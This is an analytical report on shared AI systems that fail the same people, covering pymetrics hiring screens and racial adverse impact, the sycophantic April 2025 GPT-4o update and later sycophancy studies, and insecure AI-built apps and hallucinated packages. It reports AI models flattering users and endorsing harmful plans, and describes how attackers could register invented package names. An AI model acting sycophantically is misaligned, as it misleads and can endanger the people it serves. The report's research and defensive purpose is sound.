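Fortune (2026) reported the study with a warning that a dominant vendor's quirks could appear across a whole sector. The records cannot show that because they cover only one vendor's clients. "Systemic" here means that a person was unsuccessful for every pymetrics position they applied for, and they may have found work elsewhere.

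### Would independent judges have rejected the same people?

The baseline treats applicants as interchangeable, but some are better suited to the work than others, so employers that don't share software or communicate would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for separately written programs also applies here, with applicants in place of inputs. If t is the share of employers that would reject a given applicant, any variation in t between applicants raises joint rejections above the baseline.

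Suppose that each employer, deciding alone, rejects 80% of the time when it considers someone from the least suitable fifth of applicants, and 32% of the time when it considers anyone else. The average rejection rate is 41.6%, almost the same as in the pymetrics data. Among people who make four applications, the share who fail every time is

0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.32⁴ ≈ 9%

and for ten applications it is about 2%. These invented numbers reproduce most of the 10% and half of the 4% without any common algorithm. They don't show that this is what happened, only that an excess over the baseline is weak evidence of a shared flaw until somebody separates it from real differences between applicants.

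Bommasani and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence on this point. The first is a comparison with an earlier experiment, in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was close to the baseline. Among fictitious applicants with four applications, for example, 28.9% heard back from no one, compared with a baseline of 33.3%, and differences of this size across the whole dataset were consistent with chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

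But the economists had deliberately made their fictitious résumés equally appealing, so that any difference in treatment would come from characteristics such as race. This removes most of the variation in t. Independent employers would match the baseline in such an experiment even if they agreed closely about real applicants. The comparison shows that these companies did not all react strongly to the same names or club memberships, but it cannot show how often separate employers would reject the same real people.

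Another difficulty was that the economists generally did not send the same résumé to several companies, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat two résumés as the same applicant if they matched on name, race, gender and several other characteristics. The jobs also differed. The experiment covered only entry-level positions near each applicant's supposed home, while pymetrics screened people around the world for jobs up to director level.

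The second piece of evidence is a simulation of what would have happened if people had applied everywhere. Pymetrics could calculate this because its models always give the same score to the same features. It tested 939 randomly chosen applicants on 495 models, and even the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. Pymetrics was therefore not running anything like a blacklist that makes a few people fail whatever they apply for. This is somewhat reassuring, but those 52 models may have been the most lenient, or may have served jobs that the person could not do or did not want.

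Nobody applies to 495 positions, so the researchers also ran a more realistic analysis. For each person, they collected the models that had judged at least one other applicant to the same positions, assuming that these people had similar interests. They then drew random samples from each person's set, which averaged 145 models. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

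The simulation shows that the excess is not just a result of people applying too narrowly. But every evaluator in it is a pymetrics model, so it doesn't show whether different evaluators would have agreed as much. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an earlier study in which three AI models and two dermatologists assessed the same 656 images of skin. The models were all correct or all wrong on the same image more often than their baseline predicted for darker skin, and slightly less often for light skin. The dermatologists showed no such racial difference. Two dermatologists are a small sample, but the study compares different kinds of evaluators on the same cases, which the hiring data can't do.

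Because game results are stored, an applicant who was ill or distracted when playing carries a poor result into every pymetrics application for almost 11 months. This is a plausible shared cause unrelated to the person's suitability. Another test could therefore compare how often two employers' models agree when they use the same game results and when the applicant has played again in between. Much higher agreement on the same results would mean the shared measurement was at fault. If agreement stayed about the same, lasting differences between people would be the better explanation.

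### How overall averages hid racial disparities

American regulators use the "four-fifths rule" to decide when a hiring process needs a closer look. They compare each racial group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 that is statistically significant counts as adverse impact. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.9. Researchers at pymetrics had published similar overall results and found nothing that called for scrutiny.

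Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately, as American guidelines do for an ordinary employer. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.3%) had an adverse impact, and 19% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one. If the algorithms for these positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-recommended group, they would have recommended about 40,800 more applications.

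Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain how an average can hide a racial disparity within one job. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. The warehouse model recommends 80 Black applicants and 60 white applicants, while the finance model recommends 40 Black applicants and 60 white applicants. Across both jobs, each group receives 120 recommendations from 200 applications, so the ratio of their recommendation rates is 1. But the finance model recommends Black applicants at only two-thirds the rate of white applicants.

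This finding is more secure than the one on systemic rejection. The test does not require knowing how good the applicants were, and a statistical correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The analysis probably undercounts the problem, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and positions with too few who did were left out. But adverse impact is a reason to investigate and does not prove illegal discrimination. The data also do not show whether pymetrics could have built a fairer model that served the employer equally well.

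We also can't tell whether these 82 positions share one flaw. Bana told Smith that there is "no causal evidence in our paper". She guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race, which would be a single defect in a component that every client used. She also points out that the models learn from each company's current staff, who may not be diverse. In that case, the flaws would be separate but similar. Pymetrics could address a shared flaw by changing its games, but separate flaws would require choosing different employees for the models to learn from at each company.

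According to Bommasani and colleagues, New York City's guidance on its hiring-algorithm law appears to let an auditor combine a vendor's data from several employers. Such an audit could give every client the same reassuring average even though some of their positions fail the four-fifths test.

### Shared data, shared models and other screening tools

Four of the five researchers had studied the problem in the laboratory before they obtained the pymetrics records. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Their measure divides the observed rate at which people fail with every decision-maker by the independence baseline, so a value of 1 means that failures coincide no more often than they would if they were independent. They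 used it to test whether systems that share components fail the same people more often.

To test the effect of sharing training data, the researchers trained sets of models to predict different facts about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models in a set learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from different records in the same dataset. The models' error rates were nearly identical in the two versions, but the sets that shared records generally had more people whom every model got wrong. The effect was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

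Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. In one experiment, models had to tell from photographs whether celebrities were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models adapted from CLIP, a foundation model for images, failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This may be because CLIP had learned from far more images, which kept the adapted models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

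Failures also coincided more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they adjusted the whole model. But with text, failures coincided about as often when developers left 99.92% of the model's parameters unchanged as when they adjusted all of them. A buyer therefore can't predict how similar two products' failures will be from how much of the underlying model they share.

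The pymetrics findings are hard to apply to other screening tools because many of those tools read résumés, which applicants can rewrite between applications, whereas pymetrics applicants keep the same game results for months. Résumé tools from competing vendors may still agree, since separately developed language models make correlated errors. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models and found that the models were similar, but that changing the prompt produced some variety. Two employers that use the same language model with different instructions might therefore reject somewhat different people. The pymetrics data end in 2022 and can't be used to estimate the size of that difference.

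### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

A shared algorithm can harm employers as well as applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that every firm may rationally choose an algorithm more accurate than its own staff, and that the firms together may then hire worse people than before.

In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from an algorithm. The evaluators make independent mistakes, but the firms get the same ranking if both use the algorithm.

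For a simple example, suppose that only one of 100 candidates is suitable. A human evaluator puts that person at the top of the list 60% of the time and otherwise somewhere at random further down. The algorithm does the same but gets the top place right 80% of the time. The chances of hiring the suitable person are then roughly as follows:

| Rankings used | Each firm's chance | Chance that either firm succeeds |
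|---|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 40% each | 80% |
| One uses each | 56% with the algorithm, 36% with the evaluator | 92% |
| Both use their own evaluators | 42% each | 84% |

If both firms use the algorithm and it makes a mistake, the second firm almost always repeats it. Two separate evaluators both miss the suitable person only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. But each firm is more likely to hire the suitable person if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Its chance rises from 36% to 40% if the rival uses the algorithm too, and from 42% to 56% if the rival doesn't. Both firms therefore buy it, and the chance that the suitable person gets a job falls from 84% to 80%.

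The same thing happens in this example whenever the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Below 75%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better keeping its human evaluator. Above 84%, the firms do better sharing the algorithm than using two separate human evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, which makes a separate ranking useful to the firm that hires second. The other is that this firm does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because more good candidates are left. Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but some do not, and in one of those it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking.

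The losses in their examples are small. In one example with two firms, the shared algorithm lowers the total quality of the people hired by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Employers would find such a loss hard to notice, because nothing breaks and each has chosen the best option available to it.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) works out how large the loss can get. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The price of anarchy is the best total the firms could achieve together, divided by the total in the worst outcome where no firm gains by changing its own choice. In the example above it is 92 ÷ 80 = 1.15. The paper proves that it never exceeds 2, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, provided no candidate has negative value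 and each ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one.

The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible arrangement. By the time a firm's turn comes, other firms may have already hired some of the people it would hire in the best arrangement. If these people account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the actual total is at least half of the best. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when the firms take their turns, and each firm could claim its part by switching to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms' actual total must already be at least that much.

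Kleinberg and colleagues call the answer "rather reassuring". It rules out a collapse in the quality of hiring, but a factor of 2 still allows firms to lose half of the possible value, and they give an example that comes close to that loss. The guarantee also weakens if the rankings are biased. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one for some pairs of candidates, the limit rises from 2 to 5, and with no restriction on errors the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. To know which limit applies to a real vendor, we would need the measure of applicants' ability that the pymetrics study lacks.

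### If the number of jobs is fixed

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea of systemic rejection. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. An applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. Using separate algorithms would increase employment only if it created more jobs.

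This argument holds for jobs, but pymetrics gives recommendations, and their number is not fixed in the same way. Suppose two employers each recommend 58 out of 100 applicants. If they choose the same people, 42 applicants get no recommendation from either, compared with about 18 if they choose independently. A shared algorithm can therefore increase the number of people whom no human considers, even if the number of hires stays the same.

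Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates who pass the first stage but don't get the job gain little beyond some encouragement or interview practice. By their account, Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both the pymetrics study and the 2022 experiments, disagrees. She argues that people shut out everywhere could reasonably object to the system if an alternative with little downside existed, and she favours adding some randomness to each firm's screening so that different people get through at different firms. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires this, because candidates are not equally qualified. The disagreement is partly about values, so better data on rejections would not settle it.

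A stronger reply to them is about how long people stay out of work. Ten people without work for one year each are in a very different position from one person without work for ten years, and long unemployment makes later interviews less likely. Hedden and Raghavan respond that any decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent performance, so the lowest-ranked people would change. They also show that separate algorithms can repeatedly leave out the same person. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, then B misses out, and does so again if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

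The pymetrics system does not fit their description of a decent algorithm very well. Its scores come from games, so a new qualification would not change them, and the game results stay the same for 330 days. This makes repeated rejection of the same people more plausible, at least within a year. Whether such rejection led to longer unemployment is unknown. This is the biggest gap in the case for calling the flaw systemic, because harm to the labour market would have to appear in who finds work and how long it takes.

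Hedden and Raghavan also question whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole racial group. An algorithm that ranks every member of a group at the bottom will exclude the group everywhere if all employers share it, so a variety of algorithms would be safer. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude the whole group, while several separate ones still could by bad luck. The pymetrics results are much closer to the second case. Almost nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact on Black applicants under the corrected test, so the disparities were serious at particular positions but did not shut the group out of pymetrics' clients as a whole.

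They do accept that relying on one algorithm can waste information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired better people with separate evaluations than with one shared evaluation of the same quality. Pooling all the separate evaluations into a single ranking worked best, though collecting them might not be worthwhile. They think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may explore too little. If a shared system underrates somebody early on, nobody hires that person, so there is no job performance to show that the rating was wrong. With separate systems, another employer may hire them.

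Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. An employer would then learn whether its model rejects good workers, and results from several employers would show whether the people pymetrics rejects everywhere are unsuitable.

Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find and correct with a single algorithm. The pymetrics case partly supports them, since one vendor's records let researchers examine 156 employers at once. A vendor can also retrain its models without waiting for each client to discover the problem. But applicants rejected under the old models would not benefit unless employers reconsidered them, and by then many of the jobs would be filled.

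## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Unlike Pymetrics, which built a separate model for most of the positions it screened, OpenAI gives most ChatGPT users the same default model, so one update can change the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of that model, GPT-4o, that was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even without good reason. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

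A week after the release, OpenAI published an account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to this account, the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### How training came to reward flattery

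To update GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

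The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To see how harmless changes can add up, suppose that somebody asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The total depends on how much weight user feedback carries:

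| Weight on user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

In an invented example, two changes each add 10 percentage points to a starting weight of 20%. Training still favours the frank answer after either change alone, but favours flattery after both. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter diagnosis from inside the company, which was that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. The best test would have been to retrain the model without the new signal and see whether the flattery went away, but neither account mentions this.

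### Tests that measured approval

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for it in 2022.

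The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The warning came from staff who tried the model by hand. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper of a clearer warning, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Either way, managers had both favourable numbers and testers' negative impressions when they decided to release HH.

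Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows the title of OpenAI's account, considers overruling the testers the biggest mistake, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Overruling testers is usually sensible if they often doubt updates that turn out well, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often they do. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI had no measurement that could settle the disagreement, even though it already knew sycophancy was a risk and had published guidance telling its models to avoid it.

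### What a small trial can miss

A small trial can easily miss a harm that is rare in each conversation but large in total. Suppose 500 million people each have ten conversations a week. The old version causes serious harm in one conversation per million, for instance by encouraging somebody to stop taking a necessary medicine, and the new version does so in two per million. The update then adds 5,000 seriously harmful conversations a week.

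Now suppose that the company first tries the new version on 50,000 people for a week. They have 500,000 conversations, and the expected number of harmful ones is 1, compared with 0.5 for the old version. The trial has a 37% chance of containing none. Even one or two would prove little, because the old version could easily have produced them. For an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would need about 18 million conversations with each version, or 1.8 million people using each for a week, and somebody would have to recognise every harmful conversation.

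The flattery itself was common enough that users started complaining right away, so rarity does not explain why OpenAI missed it. If an update doubles the share of flattering conversations from 10% to 20%, grading about 200 conversations from each version will usually reveal the increase. The trial had plenty of data, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. A larger trial with the same measures would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

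Short trials also miss slow effects. In its first statement, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Rolling back to a version that also flattered

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff at the company knew something was wrong. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the older version first and paying users followed on 29 April.

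OpenAI withdrew the update very quickly for a product with 500 million users, which it could do because it hosts the model itself. A more gradual release would still have exposed fewer people before complaints arrived.

But a rollback doesn't remove a flaw that the earlier version shares. OpenAI restored an update from late March known as GG, which it described as more balanced. GG was less sycophantic than HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

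OpenAI made the larger correction in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 as the new default model. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports OpenAI's own figures, which show that the share of sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, the share fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also promised to test every update for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

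Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. So the company still had a commercial reason to prefer models that people enjoy, even though its tests had improved.

### The same tendency in rival models

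HH reached ChatGPT's users because they all shared one model, and OpenAI could withdraw it by replacing that model. Sycophancy is harder to eliminate, because models from companies that never used HH are sycophantic too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* traces the research back to a test by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Later work found sycophancy in five assistants.

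*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It measured how often each model's responses endorsed something the user had done or planned to do.

| What users described | Cases | Models' approval | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday problems, asking for advice | 3,027 | 48% above the human rate | 39% |
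| Personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Potentially harmful actions, including deception and forgery | 6,560 | 47% | not compared |

The labels on the paper's chart suggest that "48% above" means percentage points, in which case the models approved about 87% of the time. If it means a proportional increase, they approved about 58% of the time. The human figure for personal conflicts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the community's verdict went against the writer. Not every reader would have agreed with that verdict.

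The rates for everyday advice and harmful actions also leave out answers that took no clear side. For harmful actions, the median model clearly approved or disapproved in only 1,432 of the 6,560 cases. Approving 47% of those would mean explicit approval in about a tenth of all cases, which is still a lot for such behaviour.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found a lower rate of sycophancy in actual conversations. An automatic grader examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their lives, and found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users argued back and 9% when they didn't. The grader was itself a Claude model, and it looked for failures such as giving in under pressure, so these rates are not comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues.

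Developers could all introduce this flaw independently because they train their models on similar human approval. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, so a developer who rewards a model for high ratings will tend to reward flattery. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the comparison of eleven models did not test how each became sycophantic. The models may also have learned sycophancy from similar text.

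Each developer has to make its own correction, as the programmers who wrote the 27 missile-defence programs did. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways users put pressure on Claude, and used them to train its next models. In a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 then gave sycophantic relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training also changed, so Anthropic does not attribute the improvement to those conversations alone.

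### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most readers had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with a sycophantic or a critical model.

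After the live chats, people who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point (10%) lower. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

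The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. They compare a chatbot that approves with one that disapproves, so part of the measured difference may come from people who became more apologetic after criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often read replies intended as neutral as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral conversation did. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but it is a reason to expect a smaller effect when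 the comparison is a neutral chatbot.

Their longest experiment followed 1,364 people, most of whom had twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. They did not spend less time with other people or become less humble about their opinions. These effects are small, and the researchers had chosen topics where unconditional approval was most likely to matter.

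In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a set of 30 economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the choice with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their view than against it. These discussions shrank the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to grow.

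Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, but still learn from the facts in the answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the gap shrank less but was still no wider than without a chatbot. If this explanation is right, a sudden update like HH is riskier than a steady level of flattery, because users have not yet learned to discount it. The experiment did not cover quarrels with a partner or mental health crises, where people may be less able to allow for bias.

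It also gives some reason to doubt that competition will make flattery steadily worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. Their participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled styles of chatbot, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The results may differ because people want more reassurance about their personal lives than about their investments.

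### A quick repair and an open question

The failures after the April update clearly had a shared cause, since all its users got the same faulty version. They also began at about the same time, as the new tone appeared across ChatGPT within two days. It is much less clear whether serious harm coincided, since a flattering answer is dangerous only when someone brings a dangerous idea to the conversation.

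Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show that the HH update caused a cluster of crises. A Californian teenager who died in April had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure dates from after the release of GPT-5, and there was no comparison group to indicate how many would have had the same symptoms anyway.

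The episode can reasonably be seen as a product quality fault, since users noticed it at once, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and no public service or market stopped working. It can also be seen as a sign of systemic risk, which makes the quick withdrawal less reassuring. One company changed how it rewarded a model, the result passed its tests, and the advice available to hundreds of millions of people shifted over two days. Users caught the change because the flattery was absurd. A subtler shift might have lasted much longer, as the milder flattery of GG did.

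The second reading is right about the number of people exposed, but it does not establish collective harm. Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as "a systemic risk to user judgment", and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can accumulate across a large population. If hundreds of millions of people each became slightly less satisfied, the total loss would be large, but it would still be a sum of individual losses. Collective harm would mean damage to something people share, for instance if couples or colleagues became less able to settle disputes because each side had a chatbot that agreed with it. None of these experiments measured that. HH therefore looks like a widespread product defect. Sycophancy across vendors is a plausible systemic risk and would be harder to withdraw than a single update, but evidence that it causes collective harm is still lacking.

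OpenAI may hold better evidence. In its A/B test, some users got HH while others kept the older version. Comparing the two groups' later conversations could show whether the update had lasting effects, but the company's account includes no such comparison. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could help answer the question.

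## Insecure code that AI tools write into many products

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update because it still ran the model, but customers keep the code that AI coding tools write. Improving a tool's model doesn't fix applications that customers have already published. If the model regularly leaves out the same safeguard, thousands of separately owned products can end up with the same vulnerability, and each owner has to fix it.

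### Lovable's missing access rules

Lovable is a service that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions, so its customers don't need to know how to program. Many of these applications keep their data in databases hosted by another company, Supabase. The advisory *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) explains how a flaw allowed strangers to read some of those databases.

In a conventional web application, a server checks what each user may see before it fetches anything from the database. Lovable's applications let the visitor's browser query the database directly, using a key that every visitor receives. This is safe only if the database has its own rules, called row-level security, about which rows each visitor may read or change. If a table has no such rules, or has one that gives everyone access, a visitor can alter the browser's request and get the whole table. The data at risk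 included personal details, payment records and access keys for other services.

In 2025, 170 of 1,645 applications scanned from Lovable's public showcase (about 10%) had databases that anyone could read or write to without logging in, according to social media posts collected on Intruder's *CVE 2025 48757* page. The share may be different for Lovable applications outside the showcase.

Palmer notified Lovable of the flaw on 21 March 2025 and published it on 29 May. His timeline records a patch on 24 April, and he notes that Lovable's publishing feature warns owners about tables with no row-level security. The feature can't determine whether existing rules are adequate, so a table whose rule lets everyone read everything could still pass. Palmer lists no fixed version and urges owners to review every table themselves.

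Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That may be right contractually, but many customers use Lovable because they couldn't write the application themselves, and they are unlikely to notice a missing access rule.

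KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports a later scan by Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, which found 159,041 Lovable projects in a web archive covering December 2025 to September 2026. Of the 34,545 that used Supabase, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. This is not always a mistake, since a shop wants everyone to see its products. More worryingly, 7,403 projects, 21% of those using Supabase, exposed records that included email addresses. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles. The rise from 10% to 21% doesn't show that Lovable's applications got worse, because the two scans looked for different things in different samples.

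The problem is wider than Lovable. Abbi Labs, which sells security checks, cites a September 2026 study of about 300,000 websites that use Supabase. The research arm of UpGuard, another security company, ran the study and found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, and 9,104 of those databases held personal data. Antipov (2026) reported more than 16,000 cases in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, under a headline that blamed AI. But UpGuard selected the sites because they used Supabase, and human programmers may have written many of them.

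### Packages that coding models invent

Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Coding models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails. But anybody can upload a package to these registries, so an attacker could publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for a model to recommend it to someone else.

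Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often AI models write code that refers to packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of those cases the package did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

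They then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never appeared again. Many of the errors were therefore repeatable, so an attacker could discover them by asking the model the same questions as its users.

How often a model repeats an invented package name matters more than how often it invents one, because an attacker has to register a name in advance. Suppose one model invents a package in 20% of a million answers, but never the same one twice. An attacker who registers one of those 200,000 names reaches at most one user. Another model invents a package in only 1% of a million answers, but always uses the same name. Registering that name could reach 10,000 users, so the second model is far more dangerous even though it makes one-twentieth as many errors.

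The invented package names can also recur across models from different companies. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions referred to invented packages, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is loose because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages it needed, whereas Churilov took the names from the answers. Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the packages it named.

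All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names invented, but his counts imply that they made up 42% of all mentions of invented names. Spracklen and colleagues had found that 81% of invented names came from only one model, but that figure can understate how often models make the same mistakes because it counts each name once, however often it appears.

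Churilov suggests that the models may have learned the shared names from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name instead of its registered one. If so, the error would remain in competitors' models after one developer corrected its own.

There is much less evidence of actual attacks. Within six months, people had registered real packages under about 1% of the invented names, and Churilov confirmed malware in only one of these packages. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names to keep attackers out. The registries also block some names, including many that closely resemble those of existing packages. But the models still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

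### Newer models write safer code, with some relapses

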